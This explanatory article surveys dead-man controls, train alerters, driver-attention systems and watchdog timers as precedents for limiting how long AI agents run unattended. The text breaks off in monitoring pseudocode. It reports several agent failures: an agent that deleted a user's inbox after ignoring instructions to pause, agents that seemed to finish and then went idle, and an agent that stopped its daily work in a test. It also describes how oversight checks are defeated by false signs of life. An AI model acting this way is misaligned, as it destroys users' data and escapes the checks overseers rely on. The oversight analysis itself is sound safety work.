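# Watchdog timers, dead-man switches and trading circuit breakers as precedents for limiting how long AI agents run unattended

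## What it means to limit how long automation runs unattended

A system runs unattended when no person or independent device is checking what it does. A limit on unattended running is a rule or device that stops the system, or forces a check on it, when too much time has passed or too much has changed since anyone last confirmed that it was working properly. Such limits are common, and most are older than AI. Trains brake when the driver stops responding, small independent timers reset computers whose software has hung, aviation law caps the hours a pilot may work before resting, and stock exchanges pause trading when prices move too far. These limits all address much the same worry, that a faulty system nobody is watching will do more damage the longer it takes someone to notice.

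AI agents have renewed interest in limiting how long automation runs unattended. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking many actions in a row with software tools, without a person approving each one. People now leave agents working while they sleep or do something else, and regulators have started to use the names of older safety devices in their guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a Chinese governance framework that calls for "circuit breakers" in highly autonomous systems, and Singaporean guidance that kill switches should run where the agent cannot tamper with them. How these devices work determines whether they would do for agents what they do for trains and exchanges.

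### Five shared parts

Each of these devices needs a sign of life, a signal that must keep arriving for operation to continue, such as a driver's hand on a handle or a pulse from a program. When software sends the signal periodically, engineers call it a heartbeat. The interval is the longest time the device allows between two valid signs of life. If the interval runs out or a measurement crosses a threshold, the device trips, meaning it automatically brakes, resets or halts the system. The trip should leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it alone without further harm. Stopping usually achieves this for a train, but not for an aircraft in mid-air. The restart rule sets what has to happen before the system may run again. A computer may restart by itself within seconds, while a pilot who has reached the legal time limit has to rest first.

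The scheme does not fit every case exactly. The sign of life is a completed rest period for a pilot and a price that stays within the permitted band for an exchange.

A limit on how long an AI agent runs needs a timer outside the agent, because agents can be poor at keeping time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours, while a timer the agents could not alter recorded how long they took. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed by a factor of 2.9, running over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopping early on 89% of the longest. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, the agent seemed to finish and then put itself to sleep. They did not test whether agents obey a maximum, so the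 results do not show that agents would overrun a hard limit.

### Timers, caps and thresholds

Some limits are timers that restart whenever they receive a signal that the operator or machine is still responding. A train alerter restarts its count when the driver touches a control. A watchdog timer restarts when the computer sends it a signal, and resets the computer if the signals stop. These timers don't limit total running time, so a system can run for years as long as valid signals keep coming.

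A fixed cap on total hours, by contrast, stops healthy and faulty operation alike. A pilot's duty limit, for example, expires on schedule however alert or active the pilot is. This is wasteful when the system is healthy, but it also means that a misleading sign that the system is healthy cannot extend the run.

The remaining kind of limit is a threshold on some measured quantity, such as a price, a loss or a number of orders. An example is the circuit breaker, an exchange rule that pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. It limits time only indirectly, since it may halt trading within minutes of the opening or never act at all, depending on how prices move. US regulators and exchanges reworked their circuit breakers after the flash crash of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Anyone who proposes a "circuit breaker" for AI agents has to specify a quantity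 for it to measure other than elapsed time.

A kill switch cancels or blocks all further actions by one participant or system, but a person or one of the limits above has to trigger it. The different kinds of limits are also easy to combine. For example, an agent might need a supervisor's confirmation every 15 minutes, stop after eight hours even with those confirmations, and lose its access immediately if it spends more than $500.

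### How much harm can build up

Exposure is the most harm that can build up between the last valid check and the moment the stop takes effect. For a restarting timer it is simple to bound. Let r be the highest rate at which harm builds up, T the interval, W the warning period during which an alarm sounds before the trip, and A the delay between the trip and the moment the stop takes effect. In the worst case the fault begins just after a valid sign of life. The timer then runs for the whole of T, the warning lasts for W, the stop needs A to bite, and harm accumulates throughout. So

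exposure ≤ r × (T + W + A) + S

where S is whatever further harm happens while the system is stopping, such as the damage a train can do while its brakes are bringing it to rest.

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and its payment system accepts at most 10 a minute of at most $20 each, so r is $200 a minute. A supervisor has to confirm every 15 minutes that the refunds look right. If no confirmation arrives, an alert sounds for 2 minutes, then the system takes 1 minute to withdraw the agent's access. Up to 50 refunds already in the queue still go through, adding up to $1,000. Exposure is therefore at most $200 × 18 + $1,000, or $4,600. Halving the confirmation interval lowers this bound by only about a third, to $3,100, because the alert, the withdrawal delay and the queue don't change. Keeping the 15-minute interval but limiting the payment system to 2 refunds a minute lowers the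 bound to $1,720.

People tend to think about T and forget A. In February 2026, an agent deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, after ignoring instructions to pause and ask for confirmation. Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. She noticed the fault as it happened, so T was short, but A included the time it took her to reach the machine.

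The formula also holds only if valid signs of life stop when the fault begins. If a supervisor confirms out of habit, or a faulty program keeps sending its heartbeat, the timer restarts each time and T never runs out.

The formula limits harm only if r, the rate of harm, has an upper bound. Physical machines usually provide one; a train, for example, has a top speed. For an agent, r depends on what its tools and permissions allow, and a single action may do all the damage, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger or wiping a database that has no backup. No check interval is short enough to prevent this, because the harm is complete before the next check. Where errors compound, as when an agent copies a wrong figure into one document after another, r rises during the run, so the formula holds only if r is set to the highest rate reached in the window.

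Actions that nobody can undo seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software. About 0.8%, or some 8,000, looked irreversible, though the category includes actions as ordinary as emailing a customer. Ruling out such actions while nobody is there is one way to keep r down, and it makes a long T much easier to accept. *GenericAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent of that name, describes an overnight session that began once the user had been away for 30 minutes. The session allowed only inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible local maintenance, and excluded payments, outside publication and destructive changes to the system.

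### How long AI agents run today

The designer of a train alerter knows what the train does, but a general-purpose AI agent gets its task from whoever types the request. The same model may fix software and then write to customers, so both r and the safe state change from one request to the next. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found people delegating debugging, document drafting and data analysis to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Inside OpenAI, people also used it for recruiting and sales.

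The most direct public measurement of how long agents run in real use comes from Anthropic, which timed turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns matter more here. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

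These figures are only a rough measure of how long agents run unattended. Turns get shorter when the model is faster and longer when the request is more ambitious. The user base also changed, doubling between January and mid-February. A long turn doesn't necessarily mean that the user was away. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and users switch that off more often as they gain experience. Full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many of them were watching. The data cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run on a schedule with no user present, where long unattended runs seem most likely.

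Heavy users also run agents side by side, which leaves less supervision for each one even when every run is short. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex turns, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. The larger figure exceeds 24 hours because it adds up several agents working at once, so it doesn't show how long any single run lasted. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only watching them, one at a time, could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes.

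Task size is often mistaken for run length. By a four-hour task, developers generally mean one that would take a skilled person four hours. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five human hours half the time. Anthropic compared that estimate with its own figure of 42 minutes but warned that the two are not directly comparable. Task size is related to how often people have to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks sized at four to eight human hours in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. According to The Rundown AI's summary of a later OpenAI report, agents completed 35% of such tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four human hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Some of the gain may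 come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

### The argument for time limits on agents

A harmful plan usually takes several steps, so an agent that has to stop for a check after a short run has less room to complete one. Mistakes also build up over a run. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the steps fail independently and nothing corrects them, the chance of getting through five steps without an error is 77%, and through twenty only 36%. But the chance of error at each step stays at 5% throughout, so splitting the twenty steps into four short runs helps only if something between the runs finds the errors or clears them away. Some faults also appear late. In one test run in *ReLiveGym* (2026), which replays weeks of past events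 to an agent, an agent that had to produce a daily digest worked normally for the first week and then slept for three weeks. *Emergence World* (2026) makes the broader claim that groups of agents behave over long periods in ways that short tests do not reveal. People cannot approve every action once the chains grow long, as Casper and Mindermann point out, which makes a check at set times an obvious fallback.

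## Dead-man controls and alerters in trains and cars

Railways have checked on the person at the controls for more than a century, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how these checks failed. The oldest check is the dead-man control, a handle, button or pedal that brakes the vehicle if the driver stops holding it. According to How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?*, it arrived with electric trains at the end of the 19th century. These trains had no fire to tend, so the driver no longer had a fireman in the cab.

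The usual design put a flat knob on top of the handle that controlled the motors, with a weak spring under it. The driver's hand pressed the knob down as it moved the handle. If the hand came off, the spring pushed the knob up, which cut the current and applied the brakes. *Electric controller*, an early American patent for a handle with a button in it, also required a driver who had let go to move the handle back to its off position before the power could return, so a hand falling back onto the button could not restart the train.

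### What pressure on a pedal shows

A dead-man control has almost no interval between checks, because the driver must press it continuously. But it detects only weight on the control, which a driver can supply without paying attention or even being there.

On 14 January 1988, two Conrail freight trains collided head-on at Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, killing four crew members. The train that had run past its signal had a dead-man pedal in the lead locomotive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, harshly criticized the pedal in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to Conrail. Drivers could defeat the pedal by putting something heavy on it, and a federal assessment of Conrail the year before the crash had found the practice widespread. The pedal could also fail without tampering. Donald Tepas, an expert on shift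 work and sleep, told the investigators that the driver could easily have kept his foot down while asleep. The NTSB added that the pedal made things worse for drivers who used it honestly, because it kept them in their seats with no way to relieve the monotony.

The tram that overturned at Sandilands junction in Croydon, south London, on 9 November 2016 had the same kind of device. It reached a curve with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h, and seven of its 69 passengers died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) that the driver had probably lost awareness of the driving task, possibly in a microsleep, a brief lapse into sleep. The tram's dead-man handle sounded a warning when the driver stopped pressing down, then braked if he didn't press again within four seconds. Investigators found it working afterwards,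 with no sign of tampering, so the driver must have kept up the pressure throughout, for which the weight of an arm can be enough. RAIB treated this as an observation and did not list it among the causes, because the device had worked as designed, and it was designed to catch a driver who collapses and falls from the seat.

Dead-man controls do not always detect even an incapacitated driver. At Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and the dead-man's brake failed to stop the train. It derailed at speed on a curve, killing him and six others.

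One remedy is to require a changing signal from the driver. In a design common in German-influenced European railways, the driver holds a pedal or button down for 30 seconds and must then release it briefly, or the train makes an emergency stop. This prevents a driver from bypassing the control by leaving a toolbox on the pedal, but it may not catch a driver who has fallen asleep. After a demonstration of Conrail's equipment, Tepas thought it possible for a driver to press and release a pedal in response to an alarm without waking up.

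### How an alerter works

The alerter, which replaced the pedal on most American locomotives, monitors the controls for activity. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), an alarm sounds if the driver does not use one of the controls that restart the timer before it runs out. If the driver still does nothing, the alerter cuts the engines to idle and applies the brakes (a "penalty brake application"). Long-distance trains often need few control movements, so a driver who has no other control to move can press a reset button.

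Earlier alerters used cruder checks that the driver was alert. One model reset at any touch from the driver, and Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System*, noted that an electrical connection rigged to the driver's seat would defeat it. Others interrupted drivers' work, so drivers disabled them. Tying the reset to the throttle, brakes and horn removed much of the motive for tampering, because ordinary driving then reset the timer.

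Federal rules now require an alerter on any freight locomotive that leads a train at more than 25 mph. The text that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025 lists six control actions that reset the timer, including moving the throttle, brake handles or horn handle. At least three of the six must work at any time. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a light must come on at least five seconds before the audible alarm. Before a train leaves its first terminal, somebody must also test the whole sequence from timer to brakes by letting the timer run out and seeing the brakes come on.

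*Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), the Federal Railroad Administration rule that introduced the requirement, estimated its discounted cost over 20 years at about $4.5 million and the savings from fewer accidents at about $2.3 million. Most freight locomotives already had alerters by then, so these figures reflect equipping and testing only the remainder and are a poor guide to what alerters are worth.

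### An interval set by distance

The rule fixes the interval with a formula. The time in seconds before the alarm must be within 10 seconds of

interval = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

At v mph, the interval is 2400 ÷ v seconds, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 60 seconds at 40 mph. The train covers v ÷ 3600 miles each second, so it travels 2400 ÷ 3600, or two-thirds of a mile, in that interval at any speed. The rule therefore limits how far a train may travel without any action from its driver. That suits a railway, where the hazards a sleeping driver might reach, such as red signals and sharp curves, are at fixed places along the line.

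| Speed | Interval | Distance before the alarm | Distance at the ends of the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 40 s | 0.67 miles | 0.50 to 0.83 miles |
| 40 mph | 60 s | 0.67 miles | 0.56 to 0.78 miles |
| 20 mph | 120 s | 0.67 miles | 0.61 to 0.72 miles |
| 10 mph | 120 s | 0.33 miles | 0.31 to 0.36 miles |

Below 20 mph the formula no longer applies, and the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds. Under the original rule, a train at 10 mph could have gone four minutes without an alarm. The railroads' trade association petitioned for a ceiling of about two minutes, and the agency agreed for low speeds in December 2012, in a second document titled *Locomotive Safety Standards* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2012). The agency cited a 2011 collision at Red Oak, Iowa, in which a train moving at about 23 mph hit the back of another roughly seven seconds before its alerter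 would have sounded, killing two people. It acknowledged that neither version of the rule would have saved them, but took the case as evidence that a few seconds can matter even at low speed.

The train travels two-thirds of a mile before the alarm sounds, and it keeps moving during the warning period and while braking. On the device that Rohter and Jacobius tested, the alarm lasted 23 seconds. At 60 mph that adds nearly 0.4 miles, so the brakes would first apply more than a mile after the driver's last action. The formula equalises the distance before the alarm, but stopping distance rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a fast train still travels much further before it stops.

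The Sandilands tram accident shows that an alerter's interval can leave a driver little time to react. RAIB found that the driver had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds as the tram ran through a set of tunnels towards the curve, the longest such stretch on the network. The tram was doing about 50 mph, for which the American formula gives an interval of 48 seconds. If he last moved a control at the start of that stretch, an American alerter would have begun its alarm at about the moment he needed to be braking.

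### Resets by reflex

The alerter's weakness became clear within a few years of Thompsontown. At 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three people. Its alerter was working. The driver remembered resetting it partway through the siding, and the event recorder showed that he then moved the throttle but used no other recorded control. The alerter should have come on again about 60 seconds later, before the collision, yet the train did not brake.

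The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) suggests that the driver may have cancelled the alarm in his sleep. The warning light flickered for about 10 seconds before the alarm sounded, and in a dark cab it was bright enough to notice through closed eyelids. A sleeping person can respond to a very familiar signal with a very familiar movement, and touching the wiper switch on the console would have restarted the timer. Nobody could prove this, and in its official statement of the cause the NTSB left open whether the driver was asleep, distracted or inattentive.

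The best argument for alerters comes from the collision at Anding, Mississippi, on 10 July 2005. A freight train passed a stop signal at about 45 mph and hit another head-on, killing all four crew members. The driver and conductor of the train at fault had been working about eleven and a half hours a night and sleeping about five and a half. Their locomotive had no alerter. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the warning signal came into view about four minutes before the train passed the stop signal, and an alerter would have activated four or five times in that period. The NTSB thought it unlikely that a driver could cancel that many alarms by reflex without becoming more aware, and concluded that an alerter might have prevented the crash.

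This argument is stronger if each alarm is a fresh chance to wake the driver. Suppose a dozing driver cancels any one alarm by reflex 80% of the time. If the alarms are independent, the driver cancels five in a row only 33% of the time. But they may well not be independent, because a driver deeply enough asleep to cancel the first without waking is probably more likely than average to cancel the second. Repeated alarms also help only when there is time for them. At Sugar Valley, the train had slowed to enter a siding, and at most one alarm sounded between the last throttle movement and the collision.

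American investigators spent more than a decade asking for an alarm that a person could not cancel without thinking. After Sugar Valley, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) funded two proposals for such an alerter. One had led to a prototype design by 1997, but the contractor stopped because it thought the market was too small. The FRA said its own announced support for automatic train control had convinced manufacturers that alerters had no future. After a 1997 collision at Delia, Kansas, the NTSB asked again, this time for a "cognitive" alerter on every locomotive running without automatic train separation. Union Pacific replied that it was fitting the most sophisticated models on sale, but conceded that "the level of cognition is not optimal". In 2002 the NTSB concluded that no such device existed and closed its request to the FRA. In 2007 it found that new alerters were about as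 easy to reset as the old ones, and the 2012 rule still allows them to be reset by pressing a button.

### Resets by machine

An automatic horn seems to have kept resetting the alerter on one of the trains in the head-on collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, on 17 August 2014. American trains must sound a long-long-short-long pattern at road crossings, and some locomotives have a switch that plays it automatically. The driver of a southbound Union Pacific freight train turned this on, and it sounded for 4 minutes and 6 seconds until the driver switched it off 44 seconds before the impact. When the Federal Railroad Administration tested another locomotive of the same series, every automatic blast restarted the alerter's timer, just as pulling the horn handle would. At 45 mph the alerter waited 53 seconds before sounding an alarm, so the trains collided before it could go off.

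Accounts differ on how many alarms the horn suppressed. The regulator counted two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded, while the NTSB told railroads that the crew would have had at least three warnings, as Fox Business' *The Latest* reported. The regulator also said it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, which killed both men on the southbound train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concluded that the two had fallen asleep and listed the automatic horn as a contributing factor. Christopher Hart, then the board's acting chairman, had described the fault in early 2015, saying that alerters were treating automated events "as if they had been human inputs", as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended*.

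Union Pacific modified the affected locomotives, a series of 40 that were then more than 20 years old. Sounding the horn was good evidence that the driver was alert when only a driver could do it, but nobody reconsidered this once a machine took over the job. The same mistake is easy to repeat elsewhere.

### Two small experiments

Alerters are widely used but have had little testing in controlled conditions. Rohter and Jacobius tested 16 working drivers from the Soo Line Railroad in a full-size locomotive simulator, which showed film of track they drove in their normal jobs. Each driver made four runs of about an hour and a half over two days, two with a new alerter and two without. Ordinary control movements reset the alerter, which came with a foot pedal for the bell, horn and emergency brake. The researchers scored how well the drivers handled the brakes, throttle, forces within the train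 and road crossings. They also varied whether drivers arrived rested.

Drivers averaged 79.8% with the device and 80.5% without it. The device set off more first-stage alarms when drivers were unrested, which suggests that it responded to fatigue. However, no driver let an alarm run long enough to trigger the brakes.

This is weak evidence against alerters, since the experiment had almost no sleepy drivers in it. The plan was to test drivers straight after a shift, but limits on their working hours ruled that out, so "unrested" came to mean at least four hours on the job or in a simulator. Drivers scored 80.2% when rested and 80.1% when unrested, so any tiredness barely affected their driving, and an alerter had little to correct. The result does suggest that an alerter won't make an alert driver drive better. It doesn't show whether an alerter would stop a train whose driver had fallen asleep,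 because no driver in the study did.

The other experiment, *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002), compared a standard alerter with a cognitive one, which set a simple mental task. Participants worked through vigilance tests for four or eight hours, once by day and once by night. With the cognitive alerter, their eyes were closed for less of the time at night and they reacted faster by day. But this was the first of three planned phases, and the participants were four university students. Each used a different alerter in each session, so any comparison of the two alerters at night was between different people, with at most three on either side. On this evidence, the cognitive alerter looks promising but remains almost untested.

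### Checking the train instead of the driver

While the search for a better alerter stalled, investigators already preferred positive train control, which compares what a train is doing with what it is allowed to do. Onboard equipment tracks the train's position and speed, the system has data on red signals and the limits ahead, and a computer calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver is not going to stop in time, the computer applies the brakes. In its 1991 letter, the NTSB argued that such a system would have prevented the Sugar Valley accident, and it said the same of Anding and Hoxie in later reports.

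Such a system doesn't depend on why the driver failed to act. This matters because many drivers who miss signals are wide awake. The NTSB attributed a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, to multiple crew distractions, probably including a conversation in the cab, and a 2002 collision at Placentia, California, to a crew absorbed in talking. Distracted drivers may go on moving the throttle and pressing buttons, and each of these actions resets the alerter.

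The system must also be able to overrule the driver. Conrail had added an automatic train stop to its locomotives before Thompsontown, but drivers could acknowledge its warnings with a pedal, and the NTSB found that it was not enough to prevent the collision. A warning tied to the signals has the same flaw as an alerter if drivers can dismiss it by reflex.

Transport Topics' *NTSB Rules Crew Was Likely Asleep During Fatal Arkansas Freight Train Crash* noted that Congress required railroads to install positive train control by 2018. By the end of 2020, the system was running on all the lines the law covered. The NTSB had recommended using alerters until the system was installed, and on track without it.

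Croydon adopted both kinds of check, which Stewart (2020) describes in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon*, a letter from Britain's rail regulator. Every tram got a system called Guardian, which sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat when it detects the driver's eyes closing. The operators wanted to connect it to the brakes but dropped the idea on the manufacturer's advice. Guardian had no formal reliability rating, and it could wrongly flag a driver who was carefully watching something in the street as inattentive. Braking hard in city traffic on a false alarm seemed likely to hurt more people than it saved. A second system, which uses beacons at 13 high-risk places, automatically brakes any tram to a stop if it passes a beacon while exceeding the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater.

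The operator's data suggest that Guardian helped mainly by giving managers information. It recorded 382 fatigue events in the eleven months from April 2018 and 167 in the ten months from April 2019, after managers had used the earlier records to redesign work schedules. The monthly average fell by about half, but there was no comparison group, so other changes may account for some of the fall.

Speed supervision works only if somebody knows in advance where the danger lies and what speed is safe there. In the risk figures attached to Stewart's letter, overturning accounts for only about 9% of the tramway's expected annual harm. Most of the rest comes from collisions with cars and pedestrians, which nobody can foresee when placing fixed beacons.

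### Hands on the wheel

In all these cases, a person drove and a device monitored them. With driver-assistance systems, the car steers and adjusts its speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. This makes these systems the closest transport precedent for a person overseeing an AI agent. But they lose the alerter's best feature, which is that a train driver resets the timer by doing the job. A supervisor whose machine is performing well may have nothing to do, so the car has to prompt the driver for a response.

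For years, a hand on the steering wheel was the sign that a driver was paying attention. UN Regulation 79, which governs steering equipment in Europe, Japan and many other markets, sets time limits for systems that keep a car in its lane. A visual warning must appear after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. After at most 30 seconds, the warning must turn red and a sound must start. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds.

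These time limits do not get shorter as the car goes faster. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 210 metres before the first warning has to appear and about 830 metres before the automatic steering has to switch off. At 130 km/h, the distances are about 540 metres and 2.2 kilometres. Switching off is also a poor response when the driver may be unconscious, because the car keeps moving with nobody steering it. Many newer cars slow to a stop instead.

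Most early systems detected hands by sensing a slight turning force on the wheel, and drivers soon found other ways to produce it. In 2018 American regulators ordered the seller of a clip-on weight called the Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it. In 2021 the testing organisation Consumer Reports used a weighted chain on the wheel to get a Tesla to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. These weights defeat the control in the same way as a weight on a dead-man's pedal, except that the car does the driving while the driver looks elsewhere. The driver in a fatal 2018 Tesla crash at Mountain View, California, had probably been playing a game on his phone. After the crash, the NTSB concluded that sensing force on the wheel was not an effective way to monitor attention.

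In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that the cars' controls might not do enough to prevent misuse of the steering feature. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued and owners could reverse part of it.

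Carmakers and regulators have moved from checking drivers' hands to checking their eyes. General Motors introduced a hands-free system in 2017 that uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires newer assistance systems to monitor the driver's gaze as well as the hands. From July 2026, European Union rules require every new car to warn a distracted driver, whether or not the car can steer itself. The warning must come after the driver has looked down for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds. These limits are far shorter than the 15 seconds allowed for hands, and a driver cannot satisfy them by hanging a weight on the wheel.

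Eyes on the road are better evidence of attention than hands on the wheel, but they can mislead too. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes forward and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car approached an obstacle, either a stationary vehicle or a garbage bag, and did not avoid it. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Many had come to trust the car to avoid it.

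## Watchdog timers in computers

A watchdog timer checks that software is still responding, much as an alerter checks that a train driver is. Engineers fit watchdogs to the small computers inside equipment such as car brakes, patient monitors and spacecraft, where there may be nobody on hand to restart a frozen machine.

The timer is a counter, separate from the program it monitors, that counts down from a fixed value on its own clock. Each signal from the program, called a "kick", restarts the count. If the count reaches zero, the timer activates the processor's reset line and the program starts again from its first instruction.

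Resetting works because many faults come from temporary conditions. Electrical noise may flip a bit in memory, or two parts of a program may each end up waiting for the other, and a restart clears both. Some operators restart healthy systems on a schedule for similar reasons. But some faults survive a reset. Ganssle's engineering guide, *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, describes a digital camera whose software could write faulty data to permanent memory, after which the camera never started again.

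### Choosing the interval

The interval has to be longer than the longest time a healthy program can take between signals. It also has to be short enough for the timer to trip, and the computer to restart, before a fault does damage. So

longest healthy gap + margin ≤ interval ≤ time the equipment can tolerate a fault − time to reset

Suppose a program normally signals every 20 milliseconds but can take 60 under its heaviest load. The valve it controls can go 200 milliseconds without instructions before the pressure becomes dangerous, and a reset takes 50. The timer's interval has to lie between 60 and 150 milliseconds, and 80 leaves room on both sides. If the valve could go only 100 milliseconds, no interval would work, because the timer would have to trip within 50 milliseconds and a healthy program sometimes takes 60 to signal. The designer would have to split the longest job into pieces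 with a signal after each, or find a faster way to reset.

According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, engineers typically base a watchdog's timeout on either the longest task that must run without a break or the length of time the system can tolerate a fault. Using the longest task alone is risky because the timer will rarely trip by mistake but may not trip soon enough when there is a fault.

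A timer with too short an interval resets a healthy program, most likely when the program is busiest. If the program takes longer to start than the timer allows, the timer resets it before it can send its first signal, and the computer keeps restarting indefinitely.

An interval that is too long is easy to overlook, because the watchdog still passes any test in which the whole program hangs. Suppose one task must run every 5 milliseconds and the watchdog waits 800. If the task stops, the timer doesn't trip until the task is 795 milliseconds late and has missed about 160 runs, and the equipment has to stay safe until then.

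Watchdog intervals vary widely. Analog Devices' *Windowed Watchdog Enhances µP Supervisors* (2002) lists versions of one chip with time limits from 10 milliseconds to a minute, and recommends the faster ones for uses such as car safety. Siewiorek and Narasimhan give two examples from spacecraft in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*. The computer that kept each Voyager probe pointing the right way had to report every 2 seconds that it was working properly. On Cassini, which orbited Saturn, the main computer had to restart its timer every 32 seconds, or the timer would activate a backup computer.

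### What each kind of watchdog catches

A simple watchdog trips only when a signal is late. It detects a program that has halted or got stuck before reaching the instruction that sends the signal. It does not detect a crashed program that is stuck in a short loop containing that instruction, because the signals keep coming, much faster than usual.

A windowed watchdog also trips when a signal comes too early. One version of the Analog Devices chip is guaranteed to accept a signal only if it arrives 23 to 47 milliseconds after the last one. A crashed program is unlikely to hit that window repeatedly by chance. Some windowed watchdogs reset the computer only after several early or late signals, so that a brief delay does not cause a restart.

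A program can signal its watchdog on time even if it ran its routines in the wrong order. To catch this, each routine can leave a marker when it finishes, and the program can signal only if all the markers are there in the right sequence. Ganssle does this with a single variable. The program sets it to a known number at the start of its main loop, adds a fixed amount at each of two checkpoints, and checks the total each time. If a crash sends the program straight to the second checkpoint, the total is wrong and the program halts without signalling.

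In a challenge-and-response watchdog, the timer supplies a number and the processor must return the correct result of a calculation within a set time window. In one Analog Devices chip, the number changes each time and runs through all 255 non-zero values of an eight-bit number before repeating, so a program that keeps sending the same signal fails at once. The calculation is unrelated to the computer's main job, such as controlling brakes. A correct answer shows that the processor can still calculate and follow instructions, but not that it is doing that job properly.

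A multi-stage watchdog checks the program in the same way as a simple one but responds in stages. One example, from *In Compliance Magazine*, has two outputs. After 100 milliseconds without a signal from the program, the first might reset one component or interrupt the processor to make it run a recovery routine. If there is still no signal at 500 milliseconds, the second resets the whole system or cuts its power. This avoids a full restart when a smaller remedy works, but if the first attempt fails, the equipment has to tolerate the fault for the full half second.

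Ganssle's stronger objection to interrupting the processor before resetting it is that the recovery routine has to run on the computer that has just crashed. On some Motorola processors, a crash can corrupt the record of where the program should return to, and an interrupt then causes a second fault that halts the processor until it is reset. Ganssle accepts an interrupt only if a reset follows soon after, whatever the routine did.

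IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, rates these checks by diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a check detects. "Low" means 60%, "medium" 90% and "high" 99%. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* gives the most that a designer may claim for each:

| Check | Faults it adds to those above | Highest claim |
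|---|---|---|
| Simple timer with its own clock | Program halts, hangs or runs too slowly | Low |
| Timer with its own clock and a window | Program signals too early | Medium |
| Timing and sequence checks combined | Program skips routines or runs them in the wrong order | High |

By these figures, a simple timer may miss 40 of every 100 dangerous failures, and a combined check only one. The ratings are upper limits rather than measured results. They cover hardware failures that disturb the order or timing of a program, so a 99% rating doesn't mean that a watchdog finds 99% of software bugs. The standard's list has no separate entry for challenge-and-response. Analog Devices, which sells such chips, says that a designer can validate a claim for an unlisted design only by deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the watchdog detects.

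### Waiting for every task

Most control computers run several tasks at once, and one task can stop while the others continue. If any task still running can signal the watchdog by itself, the timer never trips. The worst arrangement is to send the signal from a timer interrupt, a routine that the hardware starts at fixed intervals, because it may keep running after every task has stopped. The automatic horn at Hoxie had the same flaw, since it kept resetting the alerter while the crew apparently slept.

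The remedy is to let only one monitoring task signal the watchdog, and only after every other task has reported in. In outline:

```
each task, every time it finishes a run:
    count[task] = count[task] + 1

monitor, once per second:
    for each task:
        if count[task] < min[task] or count[task] > max[task]:
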